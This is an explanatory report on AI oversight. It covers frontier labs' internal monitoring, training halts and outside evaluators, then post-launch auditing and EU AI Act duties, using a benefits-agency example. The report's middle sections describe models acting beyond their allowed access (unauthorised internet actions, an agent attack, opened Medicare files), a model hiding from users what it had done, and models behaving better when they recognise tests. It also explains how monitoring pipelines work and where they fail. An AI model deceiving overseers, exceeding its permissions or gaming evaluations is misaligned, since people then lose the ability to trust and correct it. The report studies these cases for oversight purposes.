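A developer's staff usually start using a model for real work before outsiders get access to it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI keeps models off the live internet. Once employees use a model, it may get access to the wider internet and to the company's messages, code and infrastructure, so the risk rises well before customers use it.

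The approval therefore has to cover what the model can access as well as how it behaves. A model that is safe enough to summarise meetings may not be safe enough to change the software that monitors other models, and a single approval for "internal use" would permit both. The reviewers should also list every way people use the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on its contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Reviewers who checked only customers' chats would have found the filters working and missed this gap.

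Legal rules only partly cover models before release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company follows EU and Californian law, covers models the company has released. It covers models in internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight.

### Monitoring training and internal use

People can't review everything that thousands of agents do. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes OpenAI's system, which uses classifiers to inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. The classifiers pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and reasoning, and serious cases go to staff.

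A hypothetical example shows why automated investigators are placed between the classifier and staff. Suppose agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are serious violations. The classifier catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless actions, or about 1,000 a day. Checking these false alarms at ten minutes each would take staff 167 hours a day. If automated investigators clear 95 per cent of the false alarms and wrongly clear one of the nine violations, staff get about 58 alerts a day, which take about ten hours to check. Staff would not see two of the ten violations, the one the classifier missed and the one the investigators wrongly cleared.

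OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a possible problem. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a likely serious violation is a false alarm. The September guidelines add an automatic pause when nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time. These defaults are the most valuable part of the design because the agent no longer keeps running when its overseer is overloaded or asleep. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a central control can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, without relying on each research team to build its own switch.

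Monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. With monitoring, getting from a possible problem to a pause would take at most about an hour, whereas OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents nine days after it started. But this comparison assumes that the monitor raises an alert. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on 21 July, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told the researchers it had since fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this.

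### Checks that led to a halt

Developers did stop work several times in 2026.

| Developer and time | What prompted the halt | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Faulty training environments outpacing the reviewers | Changes to the main training environments | About a month |
| Anthropic, summer | The unauthorised access in cybersecurity tests | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models; higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the environments, and longer for some |
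| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run |
| OpenAI, September | A research model in training gained limited internet access on 20 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |

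Only the April freeze came from routine checks. The other three followed an event that safeguards should have prevented, so they are evidence that the companies can stop but weaker evidence that they find problems early. The freeze didn't prevent trouble, since Anthropic's earliest incident happened the same month. Anthropic suspects that its work on the environments prevented worse incidents and that gaps in this work contributed to the incidents that did occur.

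A halt also needs a condition for ending it, or managers will restart when they get impatient. Anthropic set one for its wider security effort, which moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job.

The clearest case of a model being held back before release is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did worse on alignment tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It was more deceptive, in that it wasn't always honest with users about what it had done. It also went ahead without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe.

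This was a clear improvement on OpenAI's handling of the GPT-4o update, which it launched despite its testers' unease. OpenAI also gave up relatively little by refusing, because it could go on selling GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old. A stronger test of these checks will come when a company needs a model to keep up with its competitors.

A developer that compares each model with its predecessor also needs fixed limits. If each version is allowed to be slightly worse than the last, ten versions can add up to a serious decline without any of them failing the comparison. OpenAI hopes to train further models from the same base, and each should face fresh tests, for the same reason that the benefits agency limits its team to two attempts.

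### Who outside the company gets to look

A US order of June 2026 provides for developers to voluntarily submit models for government testing up to 30 days before release. Thirty days is long enough to find some dangerous abilities, but the testing comes after most of the training and perhaps after months of internal use.

National institutes do most of this testing. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits the American and British institutes with materially improving the security of its systems. Their tests need supervision as well. On 4 August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests, which was run with the model's cybersecurity safeguards switched off. Anthropic now asks partners who run such tests to verify the isolation before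 each test, specify what the model may access, and use a monitor that ends the test if the model exceeds those limits.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the legal power to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or through experts it appoints, order changes or withdrawal, and fine providers. But companies do not need its approval before a release, so it will often examine a model only afterwards unless it uses the reports that companies send it to decide where to look first.

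Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, can see the earlier stages of a model's development. Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged in September to admit them on terms similar to an employee's, but the two companies' arrangements had diverged by December.

| Evaluator and host | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic can redact narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture |
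| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI must confirm what employees say before Apollo can publish it, unless Apollo can prove it another way |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no publication about internal-only models |
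| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic has also given METR's staff company laptops and office space, and has encouraged its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's, though Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027. thezvi points out that none of the four OpenAI assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety rules, which he considers an evaluator's primary job.

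### Secrecy and dependence on the developer

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some details secret. Some would help criminals, and an evaluator's employee could leak others to a rival. But secrecy can also hide bad news, and an outsider can't always tell why a developer redacted something.

The terms for outside evaluators have improved since the summer. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. In the review of the monitoring system, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. The researchers couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. In November, Apollo and Transluce kept the right to explain publicly how the limits had affected their conclusions.

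Readers can still get a conclusion with little of the evidence. METR investigated how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, along with some of the findings that had most influenced METR's view of the risk. Transluce's partial solution is to give the unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can act on the evidence, but it oversees the company that the evidence concerns, so a regulator should get a copy too.

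Evaluators also depend on developers for access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges that companies have supplied METR with access and computing. METR has also evaluated some models without company involvement, including DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download. An evaluator who offends a developer of closed models may not be invited back, and the developer can avoid refusing openly by delaying access or narrowing the evaluation's scope.

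Lack of time makes this worse. The outside team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement it considered significantly worse than that of human researchers, Mother Jones reported. At OpenAI, none of the new assessors can read the company's internal messages, and Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that outsiders learn what they are missing by talking to employees (Boise State Public Radio carried the story). Transluce's promise to publish which requests OpenAI declined is probably the best protection available without a law, because it gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse.

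### Commercial pressure

OpenAI says that it lost ground to competitors because of its September pause, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has proposed shared standards requiring any company to show it has adequate safeguards before its models cross an agreed level of capability. Anthropic has delayed the early training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident.

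A shared threshold would ease the competitive pressure, but it needs a measure that outsiders can verify. OpenAI favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, combined with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The figures OpenAI has published come from its internal code, and nobody else can confirm them. OpenAI has also left open how the limits would be enforced, and until that is settled, each company's restraint depends on what it believes its rivals are doing.

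### Models that behave differently when tested

All these checks assume that a model behaves in a test roughly as it would elsewhere. Apollo and OpenAI found in joint research that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour, which can make a clean test nearly useless as evidence. Suppose a model completes 1,000 trials without misbehaving. By the rule for clean tests, its true failure rate is probably below 0.3 per cent. But if it recognised 900 of the trials as tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 100 show how it behaves elsewhere, and the bound rises to 3 per cent.

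In its guidelines, OpenAI asks developers to track how often models recognise a test and to set levels that block further progress. Developers can measure this recognition only as far as the model reveals it, which is another reason not to train on the model's written reasoning.

A model can also mistake real systems for a test. Anthropic's preliminary finding about its incidents is that its models may have explained away evidence that they had reached real systems, because they had been told that their surroundings were simulated. A model that believes it is in a test may therefore take risks it would avoid if it knew the consequences were real. Cheating also distorts results. METR found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities depended heavily on how it detected and counted cheating.

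Anthropic has admitted that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests aimed at the behaviour, including a badly configured hacking exercise with no permitted solution, in which the right response is to give up. Future models may recognise that exercise too. A model is less likely to mistake its training or real work inside the company for a test, so the people who decide on a release should read records of what it did there alongside the test results, and ask for an explanation wherever the records and results disagree.

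## Detecting problems after launch and judging the oversight

The benefits agency's overpayment tool is far simpler than a frontier model, but it can also pass every test and go wrong later. Suppose a large employer changes its payroll software in March and starts reporting wages two weeks late. The tool wrongly treats the resulting mismatch as hidden earnings and flags the employer's staff. Nobody at the agency has an obvious reason to check the tool, because the agency hasn't changed anything.

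### The routine after launch

Every week the control unit takes a random sample of cases, including some the tool didn't flag, and decides each one again from the evidence. It can't rely on complaints alone, because people complain only if they know something went wrong and have the energy to object, and few complain about a mistake in their favour. In Michigan, claimants resolved about 7 per cent of the fraud cases through appeals, although most of the unchallenged findings were wrong.

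Complaints can still reveal a rare fault that a small sample would miss. Someone should sort them by cause, because three complaints about the same employer suggest a fault that wouldn't show in a monthly total of 212. When an appeals officer reverses a decision, she records why, and the control unit looks for people with the same problem who didn't appeal.

Caseworkers may notice a pattern before anyone else. They should be able to report it to the head of controls without going through the delivery director. The head of controls should answer every report within, say, five working days, because staff who never hear back will probably stop reporting.

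The agency enters each problem in an incident record, even if it was caught in time. The entry gives the version of the tool, the people affected, and the dates when the fault began, when it was noticed and when the harm stopped. Without the version and the dates, the agency may not be able to tell whose cases to reopen. NTIA's *AI System Documentation*, a US government report, quotes a commenter who wanted organisations to record what they deployed, what they had changed since development and what problems they met.

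### How long a random audit takes to find a fault

Consider a larger agency that makes 10,000 decisions a week. A fault makes 1 per cent of them wrong, which affects 100 people a week, and the control unit audits 100 decisions at random. The chance that all 100 are correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the unit has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one error in the first week. By the end of the third week it has audited 300 decisions, and the chance is:

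1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

By then the fault has affected 300 people.

This assumes that auditors recognise every wrong decision they see. If they recognise only 70 per cent, each audited case has a 0.7 per cent chance of exposing the fault, and the chance of exposing it within three weeks falls to 88 per cent. That chance would not pass 95 per cent until the fifth week.

| Decisions audited each week | Errors auditors recognise | Chance of finding one in week 1 | Chance by week 3 |
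|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | All | 63% | 95% |
| 100 | 70% | 50% | 88% |
| 300 | All | 95% | Over 99% |
| 300 | 70% | 88% | Over 99% |

At ten minutes a case, going from 100 audits to 300 adds about 33 hours of work a week. The agency can sometimes find errors with less work by choosing which cases to audit. Suppose all 100 errors fall on the 200 claimants who have two jobs, so half of that group get a wrong decision. A random sample of 100 contains two of these people on average. If the control unit also audits ten claimants from that group every week, it has a 99.9 per cent chance of finding an error in the first week, and the extra audits take less than two hours. But the unit has to think of the group beforehand, so it still needs the random sample to find faults that nobody expected.

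Auditors also have to distinguish a fault from the system's normal errors, since most systems make some mistakes all the time. If this agency's system normally gets 1 per cent of decisions wrong and a fault raises that to 2 per cent, 300 audits will find about six errors instead of three. If the agency investigated whenever it found six or more, it would catch the fault only 56 per cent of the time and would raise a false alarm in about 8 per cent of normal three-week periods. Auditors should therefore look at the cause of each error as well as the number of errors. For example, three errors that all involve late wage reports are worth investigating even though the total is below six.

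By the time the auditors find the cause, they have seen the cases of only a few of the 300 people it affected. The agency has to search its records back to the day the fault began, find every decision with the same pattern, and correct them all without waiting for complaints.

### Stopping the tool and continuing without it

In the meantime, somebody has to stop the tool. ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*, an article from a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, says a real incident requires clear ownership, escalation paths, authority to decide, a fallback, and procedures that staff have tested.

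The agency can test these with an unannounced drill. The chief auditor invents a fault, gives it to a caseworker at four o'clock on a Friday and times how long it takes to turn the tool off. The agency promised at the design gate that this would take no more than an hour. If the duty manager has gone home and nobody else has the password, the agency finds out without harming anyone.

The drill should last long enough to test the old process too. The agency handles about 1,000 claims a week. If checking one by hand takes 20 minutes, five caseworkers each working 35 hours a week can check 525, so the backlog grows by 475 a week. The agency could train more staff, or check only the largest claims during a pause, but it should decide before it has to stop the tool for real.

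### Changes that should reopen approval

A system can also change after the committee approves it, even if it has no fault and its file contains no false statement, so an auditor who checks only the paperwork will miss the change. *Board Oversight of AI* (Erpenbach, 2026) argues that a system can keep its approval, its documentation and its place on the risk register while its practical role changes. Staff may defer to a tool introduced to support a decision, so that the tool in effect makes the decision. They may start to rank or screen documents with a model adopted to summarise them, which carries different legal risks. Or a supplier's routine update may change how the system behaves, and nobody reviews it because the original authorisation still stands.

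Erpenbach wants boards to add a "functional continuity review", a periodic check that the system still shapes the same decision and carries the same risk as when they approved it. She argues for the review but gives no data on how often systems change in these ways, and she doesn't say which updates are "material" enough to reopen approval. Someone other than the builders has to decide that in advance. The benefits agency could apply these rules.

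| Change | How the agency notices | What reopens approval |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | The contract obliges the supplier to announce every version | Results on stored test claims differ by more than a set margin |
| New data | The control unit compares each month's claims with the test claims | A new data source, or a marked shift in the mix of claims |
| New use | Staff list, twice a year, what they use the output for | Any decision that the committee did not approve |
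| Growing reliance | Logs show how long reviewers take and which records they open | Reviewers catch fewer seeded errors than the original pass mark |

For a model update, the control unit runs the old and new versions on the same 500 closed claims. It has to compare the results claim by claim, because the totals can be similar even when the versions flag different people. If the old version flags 60 people and the new one flags 62, but only 40 people are on both lists, the update has cleared 20 people and flagged 22 others, and the unit needs to know why. The stored claims also go out of date, so the unit should replace some of them every few months.

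Reliance is harder to detect because the software stays the same. ISACA's *Effective change management to mitigate AI risks* warns that teams may stop reviewing decisions critically once they assume the model is always right. Suppose caseworkers phone an employer about 60 of every 100 flags in the first month and about 15 a year later. They may have become careless or learned which flags need a call, and a seeded-error test can show which. If they still catch as many errors as before, the agency has no reason to reopen approval.

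Reopening approval for every change would be unworkable because some suppliers update their models constantly, and a committee that had to review every update would read none of them carefully. Under these rules most updates need only an automatic comparison and a signature from the head of controls.

### Monitoring and incident reports under EU law

Articles 72 and 73 of the EU's AI Act make part of this routine a legal duty for providers of high-risk systems. Under Article 72, a provider must collect and analyse data on how its system performs throughout its life, following a written plan in the system's technical documentation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on these plans, with a voluntary template.

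Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority. The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to a person's death; serious harm to a person's health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. The law firm Jones Walker (2025) puts the deadlines at two to 15 days, depending on the incident's type and severity. Under the Omnibus, a company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model reports to the Commission's AI Office instead, with some exceptions.

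Articles 72 and 73 have applied since the Act's general starting date, 2 August 2026, because the Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, and these articles are in another chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *European Union*, an entry in a tracker of digital regulation, treats them as in force from 2 August 2026 for AI in certain regulated products. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, an authority would probably struggle to enforce the two articles, because they bind only providers of high-risk systems.

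Systems already in use before those dates are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. The Act also requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to tell the provider about serious incidents, but this duty is among those the Omnibus postponed. A provider that starts monitoring now may therefore need contracts that require its customers to report problems.

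According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), the Commission's draft guidance lists early warning to authorities as one purpose of incident reports. A provider can't warn them early if it is slow to notice the problem. OpenAI, for example, took at least six weeks to discover that its agent had opened Medicare files. The legal threshold for reporting is also high, so a fault that costs thousands of claimants £20 each might never count as a serious incident. An organisation's own record therefore has to include much smaller problems than the law requires it to report.

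### Controls as stated, operated and evidenced

An organisation can have all these checks in its policy and few of them in practice. According to an article on Mondaq, a site that carries commentary by lawyers, people use the word "control" for three things: what a policy says should happen, the mechanism that makes it happen, and the record that it did happen. For the benefits agency, the three might look like this.

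| As stated | As operated | As evidenced |
|---|---|---|
| A caseworker reviews every flag | She has enough time, can see the monthly wages and can reject a flag as easily as accept it | The wage records she opened and her one-line reason |
| Staff can pause the tool | Someone with the authority to stop it is on duty whenever it runs | Timed results of the last unannounced drill |
| New versions need approval | The software won't run a version that the head of controls hasn't approved | Version history that matches the dated approvals |

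The gap between the first two columns is the more dangerous one, because an accurate policy written in good faith can still fail because of the workflow. For example, a caseworker may have the authority to reject any flag but be unable to use it because she has to clear several hundred by five o'clock.

The third column needs care as well. A log of a reviewer's approval shows that somebody used her account, but it is little evidence that she read the file. An organisation can also document a useless control perfectly. An auditor should therefore pick a few actual decisions and follow each from the event that should have triggered the review to what the organisation did about the result. An auditor who asks only for the policy and the log will miss a reviewer who never had the wage data.

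### Measuring the oversight

The oversight committee also needs to know whether its arrangements find problems early, and several measures can help it judge. Each can mislead.

| Measure | How it misleads | What to check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Time from fault to detection | It leaves out faults that nobody has found yet | How many cases the auditors examined |
| Share of problems found before launch | It reaches 100 per cent if nobody looks after launch | The same |
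| Seeded errors caught | Testers can plant obvious ones | A separate figure for plausible errors |
| Projects refused or changed | Reviewers can demand trivial changes, and a low figure may mean that teams bring better proposals | What changed and whom it protected |
| Time from warning to action | The clock may start late, and the "action" may be a meeting | The first email about the problem and the date the harm stopped |
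| Override rate | A low rate can mean a good system or an inattentive reviewer | Seeded errors caught |

Detection time is the most useful of these, because people suffer harm for as long as a fault goes unnoticed, but an organisation can score better by not looking for faults. Suppose an agency found four faults last year, after 5, 10, 15 and 30 days, and reports an average of 15 days. A fifth fault started 200 days ago and nobody has found it. If the agency improves its audits and finds the fault tomorrow, the average rises to about 52 days, so the oversight looks much worse even though it has improved.

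The share of problems found before launch has the same defect. An agency that found 18 problems before launch and two afterwards reports 90 per cent. If it doubles its post-launch audits and finds four more problems, the figure drops to 75 per cent. If a committee ties bonuses to either number, it will get fewer audits.

The time between a warning and action indicates whether the people who find problems have any influence. Government lawyers warned about Robodebt five years before a court case established that the scheme was unlawful. Measuring from the first formal complaint would have missed part of that delay.

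The chief auditor should calculate all these figures, because the head of controls would otherwise be evaluating her own work. Because the figures can be misleading in so many ways, the committee should also read the records of two or three incidents each year, from the first sign of trouble to the last correction.

### How often organisations test their controls

Most of the evidence comes from surveys by organisations that sell audits, training or advice about AI and benefit if their readers feel unprepared. The respondents are describing their own employers, so they have an incentive to make those employers look prepared.

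ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) covers IT audit, governance, security and privacy professionals worldwide. Grant Thornton's *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026) is based on a February and March survey of senior leaders of US businesses. Schellman (2026), an audit and certification company, surveyed US professionals who evaluate, deploy, secure or govern AI. The consultant Neely (2026) summarises the accounting firm EY's results from large US public companies in *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*.

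| Survey | Respondents | What the organisation behind it sells | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISACA | More than 3,400 | AI audit, security and risk credentials | 12% have a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI and test it regularly |
| Grant Thornton | 950 | Advisory services | 20% have a tested response plan for AI incidents |
| Schellman | 525 | Audits and certification | 44% have AI incident procedures, tested or not |
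| EY, in Neely | 202 | Assurance and consulting | 98% have an AI policy; 47% admit bypassing governance to meet a deadline |

The first two results differ partly because respondents were asked different questions, since stopping a system is only one part of responding to an incident. Executives may also have more confidence in their plans than the security staff who would carry them out. In Grant Thornton's survey, another 48 per cent had a written but untested plan, according to Global Legal Post's *Majority of US business leaders not confident they could pass AI audit*. Manufacturers did worst, with 7 per cent reporting a tested plan.

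ISACA's 12 per cent could be too low, because 39 per cent of respondents didn't know whether their organisation had a shutdown process, and some of them may work where one exists. Even so, a process that auditors and security staff haven't heard of will probably be slow when somebody needs it. In ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll reveals rampant uncertainty on enterprise landscape* (2026), 56 per cent didn't know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident. Another 32 per cent believed they could do it within an hour, though they would need a drill to confirm it.

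ISACA's respondents reported formal, comprehensive AI policies in 28 per cent of organisations in 2025 and 38 per cent in 2026, but no one has shown that tests are spreading as fast.

Questions about confidence are less informative. Schellman reported that 74 per cent of respondents thought they could pass an AI compliance audit today, while Grant Thornton reported that 78 per cent lacked strong confidence that they could pass an independent one within 90 days. The two findings are compatible because someone who thinks they would probably pass belongs in both groups. Only 27 per cent of Schellman's respondents called their governance programme fully mature.

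According to EY, 92 per cent of organisations that put AI deployments through a formal assurance review found problems, and Neely reports that the reviews changed decisions about deployment. EY sells such reviews, and the companies that choose to have them may differ from the rest. Still, the figure gives a committee reason to doubt its own reviews if they have never found anything.
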